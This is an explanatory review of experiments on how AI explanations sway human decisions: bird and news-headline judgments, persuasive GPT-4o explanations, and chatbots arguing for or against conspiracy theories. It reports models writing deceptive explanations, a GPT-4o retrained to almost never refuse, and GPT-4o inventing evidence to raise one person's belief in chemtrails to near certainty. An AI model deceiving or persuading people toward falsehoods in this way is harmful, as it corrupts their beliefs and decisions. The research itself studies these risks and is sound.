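Participants named the species in twelve photographs, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer with an explanation. Three photographs covered each combination of a right or wrong answer with a right or wrong explanation, so the AI was right half the time. The researchers used a short test to class 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts.

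About half the participants saw written explanations that listed features such as a grey head. These counted as mismatched if any part contradicted a bird guide's description of the species the AI had named. The other participants saw the three photographs that the software found most similar, without the birds' names. These counted as matched if all three showed the named species, and as mismatched if at least two did not.

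When people had been wrong and the AI was right, an explanation that matched the AI's answer made them more likely to adopt it. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, a matching explanation made them less likely to keep their own answer. The second effect was large among experts who saw photographs. They kept their right answer 57% of the time when the photographs were mismatched, but only 29% of the time when all three showed the species the AI had wrongly named. For these experts, the mismatched photographs were a useful warning, even though the researchers defined them as wrong explanations. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but its three example photographs all showed Tennessee warblers.

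Experts showed no such pattern when the explanations were in words. Across all participants, whether the explanation matched had no statistically significant effect on final accuracy. This is the expected result if matching explanations mostly raise acceptance and the AI is right half the time.

Non-experts could name fewer than one bird in ten without help, so a warning was of little use to them. Even if they rejected a wrong answer, they rarely knew the right one. Mismatched explanations mainly led them to reject good advice. With explanations in words, they identified 48.8% of the birds correctly when the explanation matched and 42.9% when it didn't. With photographs, the figures were 49.3% and 36.7%. Copying the AI every time would have scored 50%.

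The researchers also used a questionnaire to measure cognitive style, meaning whether people prefer to take in information through words or pictures. People with a verbal style seemed to suffer most from mismatched explanations in words, but most of the drop in their accuracy came from the second set of birds, which was evidently harder for them. Their final accuracy was 63.5% with matching explanations and 51.0% with mismatched ones, a gap of 12.5 points. Before they saw any explanation, they had already scored 43.8% on the first set and 35.4% on the second, which accounts for 8.3 of those points. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues also acknowledge that psychologists dispute how well cognitive styles can be measured and what they predict.

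### False content, confusion or form

Example photographs seemed to influence people more than words did, but this doesn't show that the form of explanation matters, because the two forms contained different kinds of errors. Only someone who knows the species can tell that a text describes the wrong head colour. But even a beginner can see that three birds look different, and when the AI was right, the mismatched photographs were inconsistent in the species they showed in 90% of cases. The researchers advise against comparing the two forms directly.

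A better comparison keeps the form of the explanation constant and varies the errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI verdict on whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, along with step-by-step reasoning. They edited some of the reasoning so that it skipped a necessary step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

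| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Skipped a step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Included an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

The effect of a wrong explanation on the immediate decision seems to depend on whether people notice the error. Invented details and contradictions had similar effects on agreement, and people noticed them about equally often. If false content did the damage, invented details should have reduced agreement much more than contradictions, which mainly confuse. Skipped steps hardly changed agreement, and most people missed them. Noticing would also explain why the false claims about architecture, which the researchers had made hard to spot, barely affected acceptance compared with the label alone, while the clashing bird photographs affected it a good deal.

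The evidence from Park and colleagues is limited because they asked people whether the reasoning contained an error before asking about agreement, which invited them to look for one. The averages also combine verdicts that were right and wrong by the researchers' standard, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment.

False content may matter more for what people learn. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. A peak or valley in one part of the curve determined its class, and coloured highlighting was supposed to show where. The researchers shifted the highlighting for some groups but kept its appearance the same. People predicted 69.0% of the AI's decisions when the highlighting covered all of the relevant part, and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% when it covered 85%,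 70% and 55%. Guessing would give 50%, so wrong highlighting can prevent people from learning how the AI decides.

But people can form wrong ideas even when the explanations are correct. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI had used, 31 of the 51 people shown fully correct highlighting described the wrong one. Some participants predicted the AI's decisions well but described the wrong rule. The poor descriptions of architectural styles are therefore weak evidence that people had absorbed the false reasons.

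Confusion remains a possible cause there too. People who saw wrong explanations of the buildings found the task more demanding than people who saw right ones (33.6 against 28.3, as percentages), and those who found it more demanding tended to do slightly worse afterwards. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues did not include a group whose explanations were equally long and hard to follow but contained nothing false. Such a group could have helped separate the two causes.

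### What remains untested

The architecture experiment tested people without AI but included no wrong recommendations. The bird experiment included all four combinations but had no test afterwards and no group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation. Neither can show whether false reasons do more lasting damage when they support a wrong answer than when they accompany a right one, or whether people learn anything from an explanation that contradicts the AI's wrong answer.

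Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues also point out that each of their participants saw only right or only wrong explanations, whereas a real system would mix them, and many would be partly true. Someone who catches one false explanation in a mixed sequence might check the next more carefully, or might start rejecting good advice along with the false explanations.

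## Explanations written to be more persuasive

A language model can use the same facts to write either a plain or a persuasive explanation for the same recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the persuasive version leads people to make worse decisions. The 320 participants, recruited online, each judged 20 real individuals from a short table of facts, with a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o on the screen.

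Half the participants judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. The other half judged whether an American adult earned above a threshold, set at $50,000 in the 1994 census data and adjusted by the researchers to $108,000 for inflation. In each half, 40 people saw the prediction alone, and three other groups of 40 saw it with a neutral, a mildly persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation.

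### One prediction in three styles

GPT-4o received the same facts about a person each time, and only the final instruction changed. The table shows the three instructions and how the model interpreted a 17-year-old student's family relationships, which the data described as "moderate". The model predicted a pass under all three instructions.

| Style | Instruction | What the explanation made of "moderate" family relationships |
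|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Explain the prediction | Not exceptional, but no hindrance |
| Mildly persuasive | Explain it briefly in a persuasive style | Part of a supportive environment |
| Extremely persuasive | Explain it briefly in a style of propaganda and logical fallacies | A stable support system, essential for focus and motivation |

The extreme explanation ends by calling any doubt about the student a baseless attack. Another describes a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Software that detects persuasive language confirmed that the three styles differed. The styles were similar in average length and reading difficulty, although the mildly persuasive text about the student is only about two-thirds as long as the other two.

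The neutral explanations were neutral only in tone. The manager worked 28 hours a week, which is a reason to doubt that she earned over $108,000. The neutral explanation notes that this is less than full-time but adds that executives often get bonuses and stock options. The mildly persuasive one suggests that her hourly pay may be high, and the extreme one calls her short week a strategic choice. All three support the prediction and explain away the evidence against it. The experiment therefore varied how forceful the explanations were, and no group saw a two-sided one.

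The researchers used only cases for which GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions, which removed two of the 58 income cases and three of the 58 student cases. GPT-4o was right in about 72 to 76% of the income cases and 67 to 69% of the student cases, so a participant typically saw about six wrong predictions in 20.

### What participants did

Participants first completed six practice cases. In every case, they saw the table of facts and the AI's prediction, and then the explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. The researchers withheld the answer buttons until the text was complete to discourage people from skipping it, but a 190-word explanation would have taken only about 12 seconds to appear, faster than most people read. After answering, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and then learned whether they had been right.

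From this feedback, participants could learn that the AI was often wrong, no matter how confident its explanation sounded. People who ask a chatbot for a prediction or advice rarely find out so quickly whether the answer was right, if at all. Persuasive wording might therefore influence them more than it influenced participants in this experiment.

The explanations were also hard to check. A reader could confirm that the student had missed only two days of school, but not that so few absences outweighed everything else. And a dozen facts about a student aren't enough to determine whether the student will pass, so it was probably reasonable for people to accept some of the wrong predictions.

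### Accuracy, reliance and confidence

Marusich and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses, meaning they recorded them in advance. They expected people to be about equally accurate with the prediction alone and with a neutral explanation, less accurate with mild persuasion, and least accurate with extreme persuasion. They also expected people to follow the AI more often as the explanations became more persuasive, and persuasion to weaken confidence calibration, which is how closely people's confidence tracks their accuracy.

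Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help (p = 0.44). Both the participants and the AI were more accurate on incomes than on students, but the explanations made no clear difference to participants' accuracy on either task.

This result rules out a large effect but not a small one. On 20 decisions with two options each, people's scores vary by about 10 percentage points through luck alone. With 80 people per kind of help, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three points. The average benefit of explanations that Haag found across experiments would be about one point here. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the predictions themselves helped. Marusich and colleagues do cite earlier experiments on similar tasks in which predictions helped substantially.

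The explanations affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but not in the order the researchers had predicted. People followed it most with neutral explanations, significantly more often than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Mildly persuasive explanations also seemed to raise reliance, but the difference was not quite significant. With extreme explanations, reliance fell back towards the level seen with the prediction alone. The effect was small, since the kind of help people received accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often they followed the AI.

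The researchers found no evidence that explanations changed confidence calibration. They measured calibration by whether people were right more often when they felt more confident, so they would not have detected an explanation that raised everyone's confidence by the same amount on every decision.

Cohen and colleagues showed people an AI's answer and then, in a separate step, its explanation. People's confidence rose significantly after they saw the explanation (p = .010), but their accuracy did not improve. It was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after. Judging from the reported statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, so it could have missed a small effect on accuracy.

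### Following wrong predictions

Marusich and colleagues then investigated why people followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. They had not preregistered these analyses, so the results are better treated as hypotheses to test in later experiments.

People in every group showed some discernment, following right predictions more often than wrong ones. The difference was clearest when they saw only the prediction. With explanations, they followed more wrong predictions, and the increase was as large as for right predictions or, in some cases, larger. Marusich and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced discernment.

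A lower acceptance threshold could produce the same pattern, since the gap between how often people follow right and wrong predictions can shrink while d' stays the same. It could also explain the flat accuracy. For example, an explanation might raise the share of right predictions that people follow from 85% to 88%, and the share of wrong ones from 65% to 70%. This would leave d' at 0.65. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by 0.6 points, far too little to detect in this experiment.

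The researchers also counted how many participants were more accurate than the AI. Someone who always follows the AI matches its accuracy. When there are two options, a person can be more accurate than the AI only by rejecting more wrong predictions than right ones. For example, someone who rejects three wrong predictions and two right ones gets one more case right than the AI.

Of the 80 people in each group, 24 beat the AI with the prediction alone, 25 with neutral explanations, 18 with mildly persuasive ones and 19 with extreme ones. The differences weren't significant. Even between the two persuasive groups combined and the other two, the gap (23% against 31%) could easily be due to chance. Oddly, people with neutral explanations followed the AI most and still beat it as often as those who saw no explanation. If a larger experiment confirmed the gap, it would mean that persuasive wording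 does some harm beyond making people more compliant, perhaps by leading them to accept the wrong predictions in particular.

People also took much longer to answer when they were given extreme explanations, though some took far longer than others. Timing started once the full explanation was on the screen. They may have been examining the argument more carefully or needed more time to find the relevant facts among the rhetoric. The extra time didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

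### Why more persuasion had no clear effect

Adding an explanation seems to have affected reliance more than making its language more persuasive. The evidence for this is uneven, because only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above its level with the prediction alone, and no two styles differed significantly from each other. Still, the results count against the expectation that people follow the AI more with each step up in persuasive language.

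One possible reason is that the neutral explanations were already persuasive. They listed the facts in favour of the prediction and offered answers to the obvious objections. Stronger adjectives added no new evidence, so they may have had little further effect on readers who already found the case convincing.

Readers may also have taken the exaggerated language as a sign that someone was trying to persuade them. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people may have found the extreme explanations unconvincing, and they cite two earlier studies in which emotional messages seemed to persuade less than ones that emphasised logical reasons. But the drop in reliance doesn't show what readers thought of the explanations. At the end of the experiment, participants rated how persuasive they had found what they read, but the paper does not use those ratings to test the idea.

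Such a warning would have helped little anyway, because the style was equally overblown for right and wrong predictions. The warning could only make readers more reluctant to follow the AI in general. With an AI that is right about 70% of the time, that reluctance leads them to reject more correct advice than incorrect advice.

The extreme style also differed from the mild one in more than intensity. A prompt that asks for propaganda and logical fallacies produces exaggeration, weak reasoning and attacks on anyone who disagrees, all together. Marusich and colleagues chose it to get the largest possible effect, and acknowledge that it did not vary persuasiveness alone. A skilled persuader is unlikely to write this way, so the result provides little evidence about subtler methods, such as choosing arguments to suit a particular reader or answering objections over several rounds of conversation.

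Another limitation is that an older model, GPT-4o, wrote these texts in March 2025. The researchers gave the same prompts to the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly the same differences between the styles. They compared only the texts, so this doesn't show that readers would respond to the newer explanations in the same way.

In every case, GPT-4o argued for the prediction it had actually made. A model that deliberately argues for a falsehood can choose or invent evidence as well as adjust its tone.

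### Fluent language and persuasive wording

All three styles of explanation that Marusich and colleagues tested were fluent, meaning that they read smoothly. Fluency is different from persuasive wording, which is chosen to win agreement. A good instruction manual, for example, is fluent without urging its reader to believe anything. Because the experiment varied only the persuasive wording, it can't show whether people followed the neutral explanations partly because they were well written.

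According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists at the Dutch university found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The university describes the two as equally credible.

Equal ratings don't show that users failed to notice the errors. If eloquence added one point on a seven-point scale and errors took one away, the eloquent, incorrect chatbot and the curt, correct one would get the same rating, even though users noticed the errors and rated the chatbot lower for them. The ratings would also be equal if neither eloquence nor errors affected them. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires users' ratings of an eloquent, correct chatbot and a curt, incorrect one.

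"Curt" can mean less polished, less friendly or simply shorter, and an answer's length alone can affect readers' confidence.

A chatbot's conversational style also seems to affect how much users trust it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study of this by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Many people assume that machines lack human intuition and judgment, which makes them wary of what a machine tells them. The more conversational the chatbot was, the less users held this assumption, and they were more likely to trust it even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored because it responds so specifically to the user's question. This effect is separate from the one that Marusich and colleagues tested, because a conversational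 answer need not contain a persuasive argument.

People don't always change their decisions when they rate an explanation as more credible or trustworthy. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which language models turned technical explanations of an AI's predictions into readable stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the technical explanations alone in at least 90% of cases, and they often understood the AI's reasoning much better. But the stories did not change how often users' decisions agreed with the AI's.

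## False explanations of news headlines

GPT-4o's explanations of its predictions about students and incomes supported answers it had reached itself. Someone who wants to spread a false story can instead give a language model the verdict and have it write the reasons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how such reasons affect belief in news headlines.

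The 589 participants, all US citizens, each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. The AI was wrong about half the time. It gave 289 participants only the label and gave the other 300 an explanation as well. The researchers did not tell participants until the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

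### How GPT-3 wrote the explanations

GPT-3, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones, wrote the explanations. The researchers showed it 12 sample explanations from a collection of statements fact-checked by journalists at PolitiFact. They then gave it a headline and the start of a sentence, either "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...", and GPT-3 completed the sentence. They used the same procedure for right and wrong verdicts, so they never had to ask the model to lie. Danry and colleagues call an explanation honest if it argues for the right verdict and deceptive if it argues for the wrong one.

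The researchers started with 40 headlines and generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each. Software ranked the explanations by how closely they matched the headline in meaning and how little they repeated words, and the researchers kept the highest-ranked ones. After instruction from a professional fact-checker, each researcher independently checked whether the explanations were true. They dropped explanations that didn't fit whether the headline was actually true, then removed more at random to balance the categories. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

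The researchers also judged whether each explanation was logically valid. An explanation is valid if the label would have to be right supposing the explanation were true. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) list all the texts in an earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*. One of the true headlines was "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland":

| | Label | Explanation | Logically valid? |
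|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | True | "Biden was in Poland in March." | No |
| Deceptive | False | "Biden has never visited troops in Poland." | Yes |

The deceptive explanation adds that Biden had visited troops in Germany. That explanation is false, but if it were true, the headline would be false. The honest explanation is true but doesn't show whether the headline is, because Biden could have gone to Poland without seeing any troops.

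Some of the explanations classed as "honest" are poor, as the term guarantees little more than a correct label for the headline. One supports a headline about President Biden's approval ratings by describing the vice president's ratings, and another calls Jens Stoltenberg, then the head of NATO, its deputy secretary-general.

### Belief after right and wrong feedback

Danry and colleagues report their main results as regression coefficients, in points on the five-point scale. The coefficients for a wrong label alone are +0.71 for false headlines and −1.72 for true ones. Those for adding an explanation to the label are a further +0.32 and −0.72. All four are statistically significant. Taken at face value, they suggest that deceptive feedback lowers belief in true headlines more than twice as much as it raises belief in false ones.

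That reading is mistaken, although the paper's wording suggests it. The +0.71 compares false headlines that the AI wrongly labeled true with false headlines that it correctly labeled false, so the baseline is honest feedback, not the absence of AI. The −1.72 is an interaction term, the difference between the wrong label's effect on true headlines and its effect on false ones. The effect on true headlines is therefore 0.71 − 1.72, or −1.01. Similarly, the further effect of explanations on true headlines is 0.32 − 0.72, or −0.40.

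Adding up all the published coefficients gives the average belief after each kind of feedback:

| | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Right label and honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Wrong label and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

The gap between how much people believe true headlines and how much they believe false ones is a simple measure of discernment. When people saw wrong labels, they barely believed true headlines more than false ones, and when they also saw deceptive explanations, they believed the false ones slightly more.

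The last two rows differ by a quarter of a point in each column, which is how much the deceptive explanation added to the effect of the wrong label. The regression coefficients are larger (0.32 and 0.40) because they also include the effect of honest explanations, which moved belief slightly in the opposite direction. The regression doesn't test the quarter-point differences directly.

Most of the effect of deceptive feedback came from the labels. When people saw explanations, belief in false headlines was 1.03 points higher after deceptive feedback than after honest feedback, and belief in true headlines was 1.41 points lower. When people saw only labels, both differences were about 70% as large. This is consistent with the experiments on film details, where wrong answers alone misled people.

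Explanations widened the gap by 0.22 points when the label was right and narrowed it by 0.50 points when the label was wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, the two effects would cancel out at an accuracy of about 69%.

### Do deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones?

The paper's full title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs "more often than honest explanations", but the researchers compared how far ratings moved rather than how often. For each headline, they took the absolute difference between a person's first and second ratings, so a move from 2 to 3 and a move from 2 to 1 both count as one point.

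Ratings of false headlines moved by an average of 0.39 points after honest explanations and 0.68 after deceptive ones. For true headlines, the figures were 0.54 and 0.94. Both differences are significant. (The appendix heads these two columns "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", but the numbers of ratings show that they are false and true headlines.)

The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. It is also missing from the abstract that Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues published with their data in July 2023 under the name *deceptive-ai*. That abstract compares deceptive explanations only with wrong labels.

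Absolute change has a more basic problem, because people don't start in the middle of the scale. If someone rates a false headline 2, an honest explanation can lower that rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to three. Deceptive explanations could therefore move ratings further without being any more convincing.

The published tables don't include the average first rating, but other figures put limits on it. After honest explanations, belief in false headlines averaged 1.61. Ratings had moved by 0.39 on average, so the average first rating was at most 2.00. After deceptive explanations, belief averaged 2.64 and the average movement was 0.68, so the average first rating was at least 1.96. The same reasoning puts the average first rating for true headlines between 3.23 and 3.30. These ranges assume that headlines with honest and deceptive feedback started out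 equally credible, which random assignment makes likely. The ranges are narrow because nearly everyone who changed a rating moved it towards the AI's label.

Dividing each movement by the distance from its starting point to the label gives a rough weight of advice, with "false" counted as 1 and "true" as 5.

| | Average start | Moved by honest explanations | Share of distance | Moved by deceptive explanations | Share of distance |
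|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 2.0 | 0.39 | about 40% | 0.68 | about 23% |
| True headlines | 3.3 | 0.54 | about 31% | 0.94 | about 41% |

The ranking reverses for false headlines, where honest explanations moved people a larger share of the way towards "false" than deceptive ones moved them towards "true". For true headlines, deceptive explanations still moved people a larger share of the way. Unequal room to move can therefore explain the result on false headlines, but probably not all of the result on true ones.

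But labels without explanations had a similar effect. If the label-only group started from the same averages, a wrong label moved belief in true headlines by about 0.65 points and a right one by about 0.35. Most of the advantage that deceptive explanations had on true headlines therefore appeared with labels alone and can't be due to better arguments. Several of the true headlines sound invented, such as the one about rats besieging a New York restaurant and eating its avocados, so people may have been readier to accept that they were false.

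Honest persuasion does better on other measures. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue in a live chat for either the right or the wrong answer to two-option quiz questions. People chose the answer Claude defended 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. But the 89% includes people who would have answered correctly anyway, so Liu and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with that of a group who took the quiz alone.

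For headlines, a fairer test would use only cases in which people's first rating was close to 3, since they could then move equally far in either direction. The individual ratings are public, so other researchers could run this test.

### The 2022 forerunner

The same team had reached a different conclusion in a smaller experiment. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) reported it in an extended abstract, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just As Convincing*. In this experiment, 128 people judged 14 headlines before and after reading a GPT-3 explanation, which was either honest or deceptive. The researchers converted the judgments into a weighted accuracy score:

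| | Before | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |

Averaged over both kinds of headline, honest explanations raised the score by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24, which roughly matches the title's claim. However, the abstract reports no direct test of whether the two effects were equal. Its claim that both kinds of explanation were equally persuasive is based on the large fall in accuracy after deceptive ones.

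The average also combines different results for false and true headlines. On false headlines, deceptive explanations changed accuracy by 37 points and honest ones by 17. On true headlines, deceptive explanations changed it by 11 points and honest ones by 31. In the larger experiment, deceptive explanations changed people's judgments more than honest ones did on both types of headline. Each study used so few headlines that the ranking may depend on which stories and explanations were included.

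The earlier study had no group that saw only labels, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. It did test whether the supposed author mattered, by attributing half the explanations to a human fact-checker and half to an AI system. Final accuracy was nearly the same, at 56.1% and 57.6% respectively, and people trusted the two about equally.

### Logical validity as a warning sign

Readers could in principle notice an invalid argument without knowing any facts about the news. In the larger experiment, invalid deceptive explanations were less effective than valid ones at raising belief in false headlines (coefficient −0.35, p = .02). Validity made no significant difference for true headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise invalid arguments could help protect them.

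This coefficient is also an interaction term, measuring how much more invalidity lowered belief after deceptive feedback than after honest feedback. Adding up the terms gives an average belief in false headlines of 2.35 after an invalid deceptive explanation, close to the 2.39 for a wrong label alone and above the starting point of about 2.0. The invalid explanation therefore didn't cancel the wrong label's effect, though it may not have added to it.

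The difference may come from the headlines rather than the logic of the explanations. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines. Only four of the 11 false headlines had a valid deceptive explanation. The other seven include reports that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo and that Biden's staff had begged Trump for the nuclear codes. Many readers would resist these claims whatever reasons came with them.

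The analysis also seems to include people who saw no explanations. According to the paper's text, it covers only the 6,000 ratings made with explanations, but the table gives 11,780, the number for the whole experiment. The averages implied by the coefficients also fit the whole group better. If people who saw no explanations were included, part of the difference comes from people who could not have noticed any flaw in the argument.

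The researchers also did not apply their definition strictly. One false headline claimed that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it. They classed the deceptive explanation for it as valid, although the explanation mentions only an offer to buy, which could be real without any plan to delete the site.

The invalid explanations also vary widely. One cites an honour for Anthony Fauci's HIV research as evidence that he won the Nobel Peace Prize, which is at least a related claim. Another supports a story about Michelle Obama's divorce with remarks about Hillary Clinton's election campaign. MIT Media Lab's summary of the research, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), describes invalid explanations as "unrelated to the news title". Readers can notice that an explanation is about something else without training in logic.

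In the preprint, Danry and colleagues also had GPT-4 estimate how strongly the public would think each claim in a deceptive explanation supported the label. Participants' belief in false headlines rose more when GPT-4 rated this apparent support as stronger. The preprint reports a corresponding loss of belief in true headlines, but the two coefficients (1.26 and −1.36) add up to almost no effect. This analysis was exploratory and relies on a model's guess about what people would find convincing.

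Recognising every invalid argument would have helped readers little in this experiment, because the researchers also classed half of the honest explanations as invalid. For the 17 true headlines, ten deceptive explanations were valid, compared with eight honest ones. A reader who trusted valid arguments and dismissed invalid ones would have misjudged the story about Biden's visit to Poland. Readers can use logic to check whether the reasons support the label, but they also need to know whether the reasons are true.

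### Reflection, trust and knowledge

Participants who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test were not significantly less affected by wrong labels or deceptive explanations. The experiment used a three-question version of the test, which consists of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. After a deceptive explanation, someone who scored one standard deviation above average believed false headlines only an estimated 0.05 points less than someone with an average score. Three questions measure reflection coarsely, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

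Trust in the AI made more difference. When the AI wrongly labelled a false headline true, participants whose trust was one standard deviation above average believed it about 0.3 points more than those with average trust. Adding an explanation did not significantly change this. But participants answered the trust questions after finishing the headlines, so their trust may have resulted from accepting the AI's verdicts rather than caused them to accept those verdicts.

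Participants rated how much they knew about each topic. Danry and colleagues conclude that those who felt knowledgeable may be more likely to believe false headlines after deceptive explanations, and suggest overconfidence as a reason. But the coefficient they cite (+0.18, p = .02) is again an interaction, and adding it to the other relevant coefficients gives a different result.

People who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher believed false headlines 0.18 points less after honest explanations and 0.05 points less after deceptive ones. They also believed true headlines about 0.2 points more, even when a deceptive explanation had argued against the headline. Deceptive explanations removed most of their advantage on false headlines, but the coefficients don't show that these people believed more falsehoods than others.

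### Trivia, unfiltered answers and newer models

In a parallel experiment, reported in the preprint, 610 other people judged trivia statements, such as the claim that the Empire State Building has more than 70 lifts. Compared with right labels, wrong labels raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.38, a larger effect than on news. Deceptive explanations did not significantly add to this effect.

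Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and will accept an answer without reasons. The trivia explanations may also have given little support for the answers. The deceptive one about the Empire State Building, for example, is only a claim that it has 44 lifts, which a reader has no more reason to believe than the label itself. Either way, the effect found with news headlines may not hold for other kinds of statement.

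The filtering also limits the results. The researchers wanted to see deceptive explanations "at their best", and reasonably point out that someone running a disinformation campaign could also discard weak ones. Unfiltered GPT-3 output would probably have included more irrelevant and repetitive text, and persuaded fewer people. A newer model could write more convincing falsehoods than GPT-3, but it could also give much better reasons for the truth, and the experiment can't show which would improve more.

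A fact-checking system in ordinary use also makes different errors from one that researchers set to be wrong half the time. Berger and colleagues describe the ChatGPT 3.5 fact-checks that DeVerna and colleagues showed people in 2024. The model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but it called 20% of true headlines false and was unsure about another 65%. Its clear mistakes mostly discredited real news. In the experiment with GPT-3, discrediting real news was at least as easy as making false news credible.

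He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a much newer model without writing its answers in advance. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, then rated the headlines again. The chatbot searched the web, gave a verdict and cited sources. The researchers set up one version to draw on left-leaning news outlets and reflect left-leaning views, and another to draw on right-leaning outlets and reflect right-leaning views.

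In experiments by He and colleagues, a chatbot's correct fact-checks raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. But wrong and inconclusive answers also changed people's trust significantly, so the problem that Danry and colleagues found with GPT-3 persists in a newer model with access to sources. Every participant saw the verdict together with the supporting text, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the chatbot's reasons from the effect of its verdict.

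## Chatbots arguing for conspiracy theories

Unlike a one-shot explanation of a headline, a chatbot can answer each of the reader's doubts with a new argument, which could help it defend a falsehood or a truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by having Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The first three experiments had 2,724 participants. A July 2026 revision, retitled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, added a fourth experiment and brought the total to 3,996.

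Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and described it in a sentence or two. Many chose theories about the Kennedy assassination, COVID-19 or the attacks of 11 September 2001. A language model screened out descriptions from people who firmly believed or rejected their theory. Participants then rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75.

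Each participant could send the chatbot up to ten messages and then rated the theory again. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to almost never refuse requests. The second and third used the ordinary GPT-4o. In the first two experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence and lie. In the third, it had to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments.

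The table shows the average change in belief and the accuracy of the chatbot's factual claims. A second AI system with web search scored the claims, about 40 per conversation, from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Participants | Change when the chatbot argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Accuracy, for | Accuracy, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrained GPT-4o | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
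| 2. Ordinary GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| 3. Ordinary GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

One participant in the first experiment began with a rating of 49 for the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot cited "classified documents" and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air, and sympathised with the participant's growing alarm. By the end, the rating was 99 and the participant wrote that everyone needed to stand up and help bring about change.

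OpenAI's safety training made almost no difference in the second experiment. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the retrained version, and about as successfully. The July revision also reports refusals by the newer GPT-5.2. However, one model's refusals don't protect people from other models, and the first experiment shows that retraining can remove them.

### Truth had no general advantage

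In the first two experiments, the chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure of it. It raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the small differences were not significant.

This symmetry depends on the baseline used. Costello and colleagues had no group that chatted about something unrelated, so they measured every change from the person's own first rating. If rating the theory a second time would have raised belief by two points on its own, the chatbot's real effects in the first experiment would be about 12 points upwards and 14 downwards. The comparison between the two groups, which ended up almost 26 points apart, doesn't depend on this baseline.

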